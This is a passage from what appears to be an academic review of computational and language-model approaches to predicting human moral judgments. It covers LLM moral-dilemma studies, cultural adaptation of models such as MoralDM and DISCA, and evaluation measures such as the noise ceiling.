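In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur to predict individual people's choices. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. They wrote out each session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose, and penalised the model only for errors in predicting the choices.

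Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the original Llama model did and, in nearly every experiment, better than the specialised models psychologists had built for the task. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, and on kinds of task, such as moral decision making, that were missing from its training data. Because each transcript includes the participant's earlier choices, Centaur can adapt to that person as the session goes on. Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model adapts to individuals in a similar way, but uses explicit weights.

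Centaur was trained on Psych-101, which consists mostly of tasks such as gambling, learning from rewards and remembering items. A model can learn from these tasks how inconsistent people are and how they respond to risk, but not how much personal force affects their judgments in the footbridge dilemma. A modeller with several thousand answers to moral dilemmas could fine-tune Centaur on those as well. The fine-tuned model would need to be tested on new kinds of dilemma as well as new participants, because it could do well on familiar dilemmas just by learning the average answer to each.

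### Asking what is right and asking what people would say

Modellers can prompt a general-purpose language model for its own verdict ("Is it right to divert the convoy?"), a prediction of people's judgments ("What percentage of people would say it is right?"), or a prediction of their behaviour ("Would people divert it?"). Descriptive models are about people's judgments, which only the second question addresses directly, but researchers often use the language model's own verdict as a substitute.

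*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much answers about reporting a crime can differ. In its scenarios, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each crime has four levels of severity. Assault, for example, ranges from shoving someone in a hallway to beating them until they need hospital care. Each scenario ends with one of three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, or do you report it?

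The study used 1,296 prompts to test six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1. On average, the models judged reporting the crime to be right more than 90% of the time, and answered that they would report it themselves about as often. They predicted that people would report it only about half the time. All six models chose reporting less often when the culprit was closer to the witness, but this effect was by far the largest when they predicted what people would do. When the witness's best friend had burgled a home, o3-mini answered that reporting it was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing so.

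Using these models' own decisions to predict human behaviour would therefore give far more reporting than asking the same models what people would do. This does not show that the predictions about people are accurate. The study compared them with four annotators' answers on 80 scenarios, but asked the annotators whether each case *should* be reported, not whether people would report it. The models' error was about 23 percentage points according to the text and 25 according to the detailed results.

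The study also did not ask the models what people would judge to be right. Someone can think that reporting a brother is right and still not do it, so the gap combines two differences, one between the model and people and one between judging and acting. Adding the question "What percentage of people would say that reporting is right?" would separate the two. The models might still answer it poorly, since GPT-4 estimated such percentages poorly in Kwon and colleagues' experiment.

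### Stronger preferences than people's

A language model's choices may follow people's average preferences but be more extreme. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on self-driving car dilemmas. The models broadly favored sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, as people did, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people on some attributes. Several of the models' preferences were much stronger than those in the human data.

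Part of the exaggeration may come from comparing one respondent with a population average. The human effect of age was 0.49, averaged over millions of people who disagreed with one another. One person who always spared the young would have an effect of 1, and those answers would still be plausible for a human. If a language model gives nearly the same answer every time, its answers resemble that person's, so they could be realistic for an individual and still badly misrepresent the population.

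Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) extended the test to 52 models, including later versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Among the open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people's judgments. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, so a modeller can't assume that the newest version predicts best.

### Stronger omission bias

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, all from 2024. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better total outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the participants and usually endorsed doing nothing. In problems that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic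 than the participants.

In the fitted formula, this would mean a larger penalty θ for causing harm by acting. But a second experiment, with 474 participants, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. If a model answers "no" both to "Do you divert the convoy?" and to "Do you let it continue?", no value of θ can explain both answers. A modeller who used only the first wording would mistake some of this tendency for omission bias. Cheung and colleagues still found omission bias after taking the wording into account, and both tendencies appeared again in an experiment with 491 participants that used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

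*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the small 2024 model on 31 variants of the classic trolley story, all with five lives against one. The model recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11. The study collected only one answer per variant and did not compare the answers with human judgments, so it mainly shows how often a model may fail to give the verdict a modeller needs.

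### Consequences, emotion and relationships

Sauter and Schirmer tested contextual factors more systematically. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and you can save them only by killing its leader. The researchers then changed the story in up to three ways:

- The consequentialist version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
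- The emotional version adds the hostages' terrified screams.
- The relational version replaces the hostages with your family.

They tested 22 models in November 2025, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like the other studies described here, theirs includes no model released in 2026. Each model answered every dilemma 60 times, with three forms of the question and both orders of the options. The main measure is the change in how often the model chose to break the rule:

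shift = P(break the rule in the changed story) − P(break the rule in the original story)

In the original stories, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all of them broke it more often after each change, mostly by between 5 and 15 percentage points. The consequentialist version had the largest effect on average, followed by the emotional and relational versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead responded most to the emotional and relational versions. How strictly a model followed the rules at first was only weakly related to how far it shifted.

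A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found a different order, with average shifts of 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences. If this order is reliable, a model could choose the right option in most of the original stories and still underestimate how much people's answers change when the victims are their relatives.

The order needs more evidence, because the human participants saw 20 dilemmas covering four moral rules, whereas the models' order comes from the full dataset. Besides emphasising the outcome, the consequentialist version of the hostage story adds a new benefit, the prevention of further crimes, so even the utilitarian baseline would predict a shift. Only the emotional and relational versions strictly test contextual factors.

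Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether models' judgments shifted on the same dilemmas as people's. The table lists the best-matching model from each company or model family. Agreement is the share of original dilemmas on which the model's and people's judgments both favoured following the rule, both favoured breaking it, or were both undecided. The other columns are rank correlations between the model's shifts and people's, where 1 means an identical order.

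| Model | Agreement | Consequences | Emotion | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small model from 2023, agreed with people least often, but its judgments shifted most like theirs in two of the three columns. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that matching people's judgments of the original stories does not ensure that a model matches their sensitivity to context. But the individual correlations are weak evidence. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be statistically reliable, and only three of the 18 do. If participants were divided evenly among the versions, about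 33 people answered each one, so chance alone could move the human shift for a single dilemma by about 12 points, and even a perfect model would correlate poorly with the data.

A modeller who knew how people's judgments shift when a story changes could try to build those shifts into a language model. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Sauter and Schirmer subtracted the model's internal activity on the original stories from its activity on the changed ones, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the model's activity while it answered made it more sensitive to the change, and subtracting it made it less sensitive. The intervention lowered scores on general tests of ability by 1 to 3 points. They did not adjust its strength to match human judgments, but it could be fitted to them like a weight.

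### How training for helpfulness and safety changes the answers

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it written by people with varied moral views. Developers then train it to be a useful and safe assistant. In the method described by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), people rank alternative replies, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a reward score, and the developers train the language model towards replies with higher scores. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds between two replies a and b become

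new odds = old odds × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / τ)

where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty for straying. Suppose that the earlier model chose to divert the convoy 60% of the time, exactly like the population it represents. If the reward for declining is higher by 1 and τ is 0.5, the model will now divert it only 17% of the time. Raters don't need to dislike the other answer strongly for this to happen. They may just find caution more suitable in an assistant, and nothing in the reward encourages the model to keep the original 60%.

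The same process can exaggerate a preference that most people share. If 70% of people favour an answer and the raters reward it by the same margin, the model will give it 95% of the time. This might explain some of the extreme preferences that Takemoto found, though he did not test this explanation.

Cheung and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing models with and without fine-tuning for chatbot use. They concluded that the omission bias and the tendency to answer "no" probably come from the fine-tuning. Sauter and Schirmer's results also fit this explanation. Newer models from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to follow rules more strictly than older ones, and the newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were also less sensitive to context. But successive models also differ in size and training text, so we can't conclude from this trend that safety training caused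 the change.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compares four versions of OLMo, an open model, that differ in size and type of later training. Their predictions of how often people report crimes ranged from 11% to 78%, so size and later training can change a model's predictions about people as well as its own moral judgments. All four had received some training as assistants, because the study needed models that reliably follow instructions. A model that has only learned to predict text may keep more of the variety in human opinion, but it follows instructions less reliably, so it is harder to get a usable answer from it. Fine-tuning such a model on people's choices, as Binz and colleagues did, teaches it the answer format without rewarding it for sounding like a good assistant.

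## Making one model fit several cultures

A model built from one population's judgments can fail in another for several reasons, each of which requires changing a different part of the model.

| Part of the model | What differs between cultures | What the modeller needs from each culture |
|---|---|---|
| List of sacred values | Whether people will trade a forest, for example | Answers about what people refuse to trade |
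| Rules | Whether people approve of sacrificing some lives for others | Judgments and people's reasons for them |
| Remembered stories | Which solved cases the program can copy | Stories that most people know |
| Numerical weights | How much each contextual factor counts | Judgments of many dilemmas |
| Prompt for a language model | The language, and any country or person it describes | Nothing, or survey data for the description |

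Some of these changes affect more dilemmas than others. Adding forests to a list of sacred values affects only dilemmas about forests, but a new weight on personal force changes the prediction for every dilemma in which someone pushes a victim.

### The Iranian survey

A modeller can adapt MoralDM to another culture by replacing its list of sacred values, which takes a few lines of code. Dehghani gives the example of the Menominee, a Native American people who hold nature sacred, unlike European Americans in the same region. The modeller would add nature to the list only in the Menominee version.

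Changing the list was not enough in Iran. Dehghani gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 University of Tehran students and final-year school students preparing for college. He recorded how many held the value at stake sacred and what those people chose.

| Dilemma | Held the value sacred | Choice of most people who did |
|---|---|---|
| Famine convoy | 67% | Act (79%) |
| Fish species | 42% | Act (81%) |
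| Old-growth forest | 29% | Refuse (89%) |
| Factory funding | 23% | Refuse (85%) |

MoralDM predicts refusal whenever one of these values is on its list, so it was wrong about most of the people who held life or fish sacred. In the convoy case, it also mispredicted the majority's choice. There, 67% of participants held life sacred and 79% of that group chose to divert the trucks, so at least 53% of all participants did.

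Many of these participants said it is justified to sacrifice a smaller group of lives to save a larger one. Dehghani saw this as a separate kind of reasoning, in which people still hold lives sacred but give some up to protect others. He connected it to the importance of sacrifice in Iranian culture and added a rule to MoralDM. If the option with the highest utility requires sacrificing a sacred value, and the culture approves of sacrificing that kind of value, the program chooses that option. With this rule, MoralDM matched the Iranian participants in all four cases.

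Dehghani wrote the rule after seeing these answers, so the match shows that MoralDM can accommodate the rule but doesn't show that it can predict what Iranians will choose. The rule also selects the same option as the utilitarian baseline. He doesn't say whether the four matches are with all participants or only those with sacred values. If he means the majority of all participants, the baseline would probably match all four too, because he reports that most people weighed costs and benefits in the other three dilemmas.

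The only evidence that separates the new rule from the baseline is the reasons people give, and this evidence is weak because a utilitarian could give the same reasons for diverting the convoy. A better test would offer people something nobody holds sacred, such as a large sum of money, in exchange for some lives. People who sacrifice lives only to protect other lives should refuse any sum, while people who add up utilities should accept if the sum is large enough.

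It is also unclear how much of the result comes from Iranian culture. The survey had no American comparison group, and Bartels and Medin found that American students who held more protected values also accepted more harm, provided the questions were asked in a certain way.

### Stories that a culture remembers

MoralDM copies decisions from similar cases in its memory, so a modeller can also adapt it to a culture by adding that culture's best-known stories. Dehghani points to a formal version of this reasoning by analogy in Islamic law, called qiyas. For example, the Qur'an forbids wine, and jurists extend the ban to nabidh, a drink made from dates, because it is also intoxicating.

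To find stories that most Iranians know, Dehghani asked 199 people online to list ten. He compiled the most common ones that were neither religious nor political, and all of them praised sacrifice. His experiments used three stories:

- A champion wrestler, Pourya Vali, loses a match on purpose so that his opponent can buy a house.
- During the Iran–Iraq war, a boy named Hossein Fahmideh stops a tank by jumping under it with a grenade.
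- A farmer sets his coat on fire and stands on a railway line to warn a train about a landslide.

Participants saw only altered versions of the original stories, which stopped before the decision. One version of the wrestler story changed surface details, so the match became table tennis and the prize would pay for a wedding. Another kept the wrestling but changed the structure, so the opponent would spend the prize on expensive clothes for his mother. A third changed both. The first two stories also had a version that changed the sacred value at stake. The participants were 364 Iranians and 48 students at Northwestern University in the United States. The table shows the percentage who chose the sacrifice.

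| Story and group | Surface changed | Structure changed | Both changed | Sacred value changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler, Iranians | 83 | 65 | 82 | 68 |
| Wrestler, Americans | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boy soldier, Iranians | 50 | 32 | 45 | 30 |
| Boy soldier, Americans | 33 | 17 | 25 | 22 |
| Farmer, Iranians | 83 | 56 | 47 | – |
| Farmer, Americans | 46 | 37 | 48 | – |

In all three stories, Iranians chose sacrifice less often when the structure changed than when only surface details did. This fits Dehghani's hypothesis that people copy a decision from a remembered story if the relations in the two cases match. However, the structural changes also made the sacrifice less worthwhile. One replaced a house with expensive clothes, which matter less. In the new war story, the boy's commander could order a strike on the attackers, and in the new farmer story, the station manager could reroute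 the train. These changes would give people a reason to choose sacrifice less often even if they had never heard the originals.

The American answers moved in the same direction in all three stories, but not reliably. With only about 12 to 16 Americans per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real change. Dehghani calculates that a larger American sample would probably still not have shown the full Iranian pattern, but his calculation relies on estimates from this small sample.

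The war story allows a cleaner comparison because the numbers and risks stay the same. In the surface version, set in the war between Bosnia and Serbia, 50% of Iranians thought the boy should give his life to stop enemy buses. Only 30% thought so when the boy was Serbian and the buses were Bosnian. Dehghani attributes the drop to the sacredness of defending Muslim land.

Participants also said which story the dilemma reminded them of. In the surface version of the wrestler story, 66% of Iranians named Pourya Vali. If Dehghani's percentages all refer to the full group, 83% of those who named him chose sacrifice, compared with about 82% of those who did not. For the farmer story, the corresponding figures were about 88% and 50%. A specific memory may matter more for the farmer story, which Iranian children read in third grade, while the wrestler results may reflect a general approval of sacrifice.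 But people can draw on a story without naming it, so this comparison can't rule out that memory influenced their choices.

Dehghani then stored the three original stories in MoralDM and ran the altered versions. When only surface details differed, the program chose the same sacrifice as in the original. When the structure or sacred value differed, it found that the agent's intention no longer had the same moral value, so it rejected the match. It then used its rules, which selected the option that was best for the agent. To simulate the Americans, he removed the stories from memory, and the program chose the agent's own gain every time.

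The simulation reproduced the direction of the main effect, but it predicted no sacrifice in the structural version of the wrestler story, where 65% of Iranians chose sacrifice. Scored against the majority's answer, as in Dehghani's earlier tests, the program matches six of the 11 Iranian results and misses four. People split evenly on the other one. The program matches all 11 American results, but any model that always predicts self-interest would too.

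The dissertation calls the option without sacrifice "utilitarian", but it means the option with the highest utility for the agent. The utilitarian baseline counts everyone affected, so it could well favour the boy's sacrifice in the original war story, where one death saves many people. The experiments are therefore better evidence about when people put others before themselves than about when they reject the best total outcome.

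### Weights for each country

A statistical model can represent cultural differences with numbers instead of rules or stories. In the hierarchical model by Kim and colleagues, a group can be a country, a culture or a region. Person i in group g has a set of weights drawn from that group's distribution:

wᵢ ~ N(w^g, Σ^g)

Here w^g is the group's average weights, and Σ^g describes how much the weights vary among people in the group and which weights tend to go together. Two countries can therefore have the same average weights but different amounts of disagreement. MoralDM cannot represent this difference with one set of rules per culture.

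To help countries with little data, a modeller can add another level, in which each country's average is a draw from a worldwide distribution. Suppose that the worldwide average weight on personal force is 1.0, with a variance of 0.04 between countries and 0.36 between people in the same country. Nine people from a new country have an average weight of 1.6. The variance of that average is 0.36/9 = 0.04, so the model gives it as much influence as the worldwide figure and estimates 1.3. With one person it would estimate 1.06, and with 900 people 1.59. (This assumes that each person's weight is known exactly. In practice, errors in measuring it would keep the estimates closer to 1.0.)

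The result also depends on how much countries differ. If the variance between countries were only 0.0025, the nine people would raise the estimate to just 1.04. The model can learn this variance separately for each weight from countries with plenty of data. For example, if countries differ a lot in their overall acceptance of sacrifice but not in the gap between the switch and loop dilemmas, a small sample would change the first estimate more than the second.

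Sharing information in this way can hide an unusual culture. Suppose people in nearly every country in the data excuse accidents, but people in one society do not. If the sample from that society is small, the model will attribute part of the difference to chance and pull its estimate towards the average. Grouping similar countries first would help, but the modeller would need independent evidence of which countries are similar. Sharing also cannot correct a biased sample. If all nine people are students, the weights estimated for the country will be those of its students.

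### Changing the language of the prompt

A modeller can try to adapt a language model to another culture by writing the prompt in another language, since the model has no list of sacred values or table of weights to edit. If the model learned moral views along with each language, a dilemma written in Japanese might produce answers closer to those of people in Japan.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models on MultiTP, a set of Moral Machine dilemmas in more than 100 languages, and compared their choices with human decisions from the original website. Most models did not align strongly with human preferences. They did about as well in languages with little training text as in those with a lot, so a shortage of text does not seem to explain the weak alignment.

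*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between languages when it asked 13 open models whether actions were permissible in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The researchers translated three of their four datasets into the other languages. Two of these contained human judgments from English sources, and one contained judgments from Chinese annotators. The fourth dataset, UniMoral, had judgments collected separately in each language, so a model could score well in Hindi only by matching Hindi speakers.

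On UniMoral, the models' F1 scores out of 100 were 75 in English, 63 in Spanish, 62 in Chinese, 57 in Russian, 47 in Arabic and 32 in Hindi. On the Chinese dataset, the models did best in Russian (51) and slightly better in English than in Chinese. The models did not reliably give the same answers as the people who made the judgments, even when used in those people's language.

A model can score poorly in Hindi either because it misunderstands the story or because it does not know how Hindi speakers judge it. People may also agree with one another less in some languages, which makes the majority answer harder to predict. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could translate the Hindi dilemmas into English and ask the model what most Hindi speakers would say. If the score rose sharply, the main problem would be the model's Hindi. Differences in how hard the text is to understand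 might also help explain why the two studies differ, since MultiTP's scenes follow a fixed pattern and may be easier to understand than UniMoral's stories.

Farid and colleagues also examined the explanations that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its answers. Another language model scored these explanations for ten ethical theories. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where deontological reasoning was the most common. An expert checked 40 of the explanations, in English and Hindi only, and mostly agreed with the scores. Changing the language therefore changed the model's verdicts more than its stated reasons, though those reasons may not have produced the verdicts.

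Models may also underestimate how much moral views differ between countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral scores with international surveys. The models' scores often varied less between countries than the survey results did, and their groupings of countries matched the survey groupings poorly.

### Robots that decide whom to help first

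Ng and Kasneci looked for differences between countries in less deadly dilemmas. They wrote nine scenarios in which a robot must choose whom to help first, such as three dementia patients or one, a child or a grandparent, and a chief executive or a homeless patient. They paired the United States with English, China with Chinese, Japan with Japanese and Mexico with Spanish. They tested four models with four styles of prompt and collected 100 answers per condition, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

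The benchmark was how strongly people in each country preferred to spare more people, younger people or people of higher status in the Moral Machine. Ng and Kasneci mainly tested whether the models ranked the countries in the same order as the Moral Machine data. A model that always spares the larger group gets the direction of that preference right in every country but misses differences in strength, such as the one between Japan and the United States.

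The models often did this. They also tracked the human preferences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. Asking a model to reason first sometimes made the results worse. Prompts with contrasting examples from different cultures improved the results most consistently, but these examples may supply part of the answer.

The human data in this audit concern fatal car crashes, so a low score does not prove that a model is wrong about robots. Ng and Kasneci assume that the order of countries stays the same when the question changes from whom to spare to whom to help first. To confirm this, people in each country would need to judge the robot scenarios. Four countries can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a random order would be correct about 4% of the time.

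### A panel of personas

A prompt can describe a person who lives in a country instead of naming the country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCA, a method that uses a panel of such descriptions, called personas, to adjust an existing language model's answers. DISCA requires no further training and no moral judgments from the country.

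Each country has four personas, written in its own language: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and a description of the country as a whole. They draw on the World Values Survey, which covers people's beliefs and values in about 66 countries and territories. The country profiles come from *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), which also examines whether a model playing such a persona answers the survey as the corresponding group does.

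For each dilemma, DISCA gives the model the four persona prompts and one plain prompt. It reads how strongly the model favours one option over the other under each prompt, and then takes these steps:

1. It averages the four personas' results and blends the average with the result from the plain prompt.
2. It searches near the personas' average for an adjustment that none of the personas strongly opposes.
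3. It runs the search twice and keeps less of the adjustment if the two runs disagree.
4. It pulls the result towards a running average of its earlier results for the same country.

The reasoning behind the method is that a divided panel is a less reliable guide. Suppose that the model's answer needs to move by an unknown amount Δ to match the country, and that N personas estimate the right answer with independent errors of variance τ². The best share of the panel's correction to apply is then

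γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N)

With four personas and Δ = 1, the best share, γ, is 80% when τ² is 1 and 50% when τ² is 4. DISCA cannot calculate γ because Δ is unknown. It only imitates the rule by making smaller adjustments when its two searches disagree.

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested DISCA on MultiTP dilemmas in 20 countries. The human target for each country is six numbers from the Moral Machine, which show how often people spare humans over animals, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, people of higher status over those of lower status, and more lives over fewer. If h₁ to h₆ are these numbers and m₁ to m₆ are the model's, the error is

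error = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²)

The table shows the average error over the 20 countries. The last column is the correlation between the adjusted model's six preferences and people's, also averaged over countries.

| Model | Error without DISCA | Error with DISCA | Countries improved | Correlation with DISCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.849 | 0.668 | 20 | −0.01 |
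| Magistral-Small-2509 | 0.403 | 0.350 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 | 0.454 | 0.346 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.575 | 0.466 | 20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.453 | 0.362 | 17 | 0.45 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.638 | 0.571 | 17 | −0.35 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.495 | 0.478 | 14 | 0.46 |

DISCA reduced the error by 10 to 24% for six of the models and by 3% for the smallest. For Phi-4, the error fell from about 19 to 14 percentage points per attribute. Two models still had a correlation at or below zero, so the method can bring a model's numbers closer to people's without getting the order of the preferences right. The gains were also uneven. In Iran, DISCA reduced the error for four models but raised it for three, by about a third for Phi-4.

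Most of the gain came from averaging the personas and from the running average. Removing the adjustment in the second and third steps slightly reduced the error for all seven models, so measuring disagreement, which DISCA is named for, did not improve average accuracy. The running average mixes all six attributes and supplies 93% of the result by the last of a country's 310 dilemmas, so it tends to make the model answer different kinds of dilemma alike.

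Part of the gain also comes from making the model less extreme. Human targets are averages over people who disagree, so a model with strong preferences can reduce its error just by weakening them. When Dao-Sy and colleagues divided the original models' preference scores by eight, using no cultural information, four of the seven models had a smaller error than with DISCA. They could see the human answers when they chose eight, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that a model's error can fall without any knowledge of a culture.

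### Real differences or stereotypes

If the personas carry real information about a country, replacing them with another country's personas should make the predictions worse. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested this with two Qwen2.5 models. The wrong personas raised the error by only 0.001 to 0.003 for the 7B model and by about 0.02 for the 14B model. The 14B increase was statistically reliable only when the personas came from the most different country available. The correct personas gave better results in 10 to 12 of the 20 countries, about as many as expected by chance.

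A second check compared each country's predictions with the human answers from a randomly chosen other country. The predictions matched the correct country no better than the random one. The method does reduce error on MultiTP, but there is little sign that it learned what distinguishes one country from another. A useful comparison would be a model that predicts the worldwide human average for every country, as a hierarchical model does before it has data from a country.

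Prompts that describe a person can also exaggerate differences between groups. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite research in which giving a language model a social or political identity changed its moral decisions more than the same identity changes people's. The persona would then be something like a stereotype, shifting decisions in the right direction but too far. Mohammadi and colleagues found differences that were too small, so a modeller can't apply the same correction to every model and prompt.

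One way to measure both errors is to compare each country's distance from the worldwide average in the human data and in the model:

human difference = k × model difference

If k is 1, the model's differences are the right size. A k between 0 and 1 means the model exaggerates them, a k above 1 means it compresses them, and a k of 0 means they contain no information. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 45% in another accept the sacrifice in the footbridge dilemma. A model that predicts 70% and 20% makes the gap 50 points instead of 15, so k is 0.3. A model that predicts 53% and 51% makes the gap only 2 points, so k is 7.5. Both models rank the countries correctly, so a correlation would not distinguish them.

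Even with k at 1, a model can stereotype the people within a country by giving them all the same answer. MoralDM's sacrifice rule, for example, predicts that every Iranian who holds life sacred will divert the convoy, but 21% of them refused. DISCA includes three age groups for each country, but one language model simulates all three, so their disagreements may not resemble those between young and old people who live there. Kim and colleagues' model estimates variation within a country from its people's answers, so it needs human judgments that DISCA doesn't require.

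## Testing a model against human judgments

MoralDM gave the majority's answer to all of its first eight dilemmas, the intention model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average answers, and Sivill's refitted Moral Machine model predicted 82% of held-out choices. These scores aren't comparable because each measures something different. Some measures are also much easier to score well on than others, so a model can have an excellent score and still make large errors.

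### From the majority's answer to each person's answer

The easiest test is whether the model picks the option most people chose, which is how Dehghani and colleagues scored MoralDM. This test does not account for the size of the majority.

Studies that use rating scales usually report the correlation between the model's ratings and people's average ratings. This is a stricter test, because the model has to get both the order of the acts and the relative distances between them roughly right. But adding the same number to all the model's ratings, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose people's average ratings of four acts are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model's ratings are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The model's rating is always twice the human average minus 3, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet the model's ratings are off by 1, 0, 1 and 2 points,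 an average error of 1 point.

A total utility has no natural unit, so correlation may be the best available measure for a model that produces one. If the model rates acts on the participants' own scale, the modeller should also report the size of the error. A common choice is the mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily:

mean squared error = average of (model's rating − human average)²

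Models can rank differently on correlation and on error. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with people on 144 moral scenarios, rated from −4 to 4. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people's average ratings (0.97), but Qwen-3-32B had the lowest mean squared error (0.57, compared with 1.00 for GPT-5).

Averages leave out disagreement, so a stricter test uses the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to everyone's actual answers. Let yᵢ be 1 if answer i is a refusal and 0 if it isn't, and let pᵢ be the model's probability of a refusal. In the form that Sivill uses for the Moral Machine model, the likelihood is the product, over all answers, of

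pᵢ^yᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

Modellers often convert this into an average penalty per answer, as in fine-tuning. If 63% of people refuse to divert the convoy, a model that predicts 63% has an average penalty of 0.66, and a coin flip has 0.69. A model that predicts 95% has a penalty of 1.14, which is worse than the coin flip even though the model correctly predicts the majority answer. A model that is certain of one answer has an infinite penalty if anyone gives the other, so modellers can't score MoralDM this way until they add an error rate to it.

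A model with more adjustable parameters can usually achieve a higher likelihood on the data it was fitted to. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better, compensates by adding 2 for each parameter, but this has almost no effect on very large datasets. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) studied about 15 million Moral Machine choices. Their neural network had a better AIC than their simple model, even though it had over 3,000 parameters and the simple model had 22. With that much data, the network can offset 3,000 extra parameters by improving the average log-likelihood per choice by about 0.0002.

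### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how much people disagree with each other and with themselves. For a model that predicts the same answer for everyone, the ceiling on accuracy is the average size of the majority across cases. If 63% refuse in the convoy case, 81% accept the switch case and 51% accept the footbridge case, the ceiling is 65%. A model that predicts 64% of these answers correctly can improve by at most one percentage point.

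A model that adapts to each person can do better, up to a limit set by how consistently people answer. To estimate this limit, an experimenter can ask the same questions twice, far enough apart for people to forget their answers. Suppose people repeat their answer 90% of the time and everyone gives their usual answer with the same probability q. Then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.9, so q is about 0.95, and no model can predict more than 95% of the answers.

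For average ratings, the usual method is to split the participants into two random halves and correlate the halves' averages. Each half has fewer people than the full sample, so its averages are noisier. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this, and the square root of the result is the ceiling on a model's correlation:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

ceiling = √reliability

If the halves correlate at 0.80, the reliability is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94.

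Splitting the sample also shows how small a model's error could be. When Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their participants in half, the two halves' average ratings of a scenario typically differed by 0.23 points. They argue that a statistically reliable gap between a model and people may therefore have little practical importance, since two groups of people differ reliably too. But a perfect model would be off by only about 0.12 points, because the difference between two half-samples is typically twice the sampling error in the full sample's average. If the errors are normally distributed, its mean squared error would be about 0.02. The best of the four language models had a mean squared error of 0.57, so noise in the human data explains very little of its error.

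A ceiling calculated from only a few answers per dilemma will be too high. If five people answer each dilemma and opinion in the population is evenly divided, the majority in the data will average 69%, although no model can predict more than 50% of new answers. A modeller can avoid this by finding the majority answer in one half of the data and scoring it on the other half.

### Simple rules that match MoralDM

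Someone who flips a coin for each dilemma has a 0.004 probability (1/256) of matching the majority on all eight. The probability of matching it on at least 11 of 12, MoralDM's score on Ritov and Baron's scenarios, is about 0.003 (13/4,096). Both calculations assume that the dilemmas are independent, which is doubtful because many of them share a structure. If a coin flipper always got the four dilemmas from each study in the first test either all right or all wrong, the probability of getting all eight right would be 1/4.

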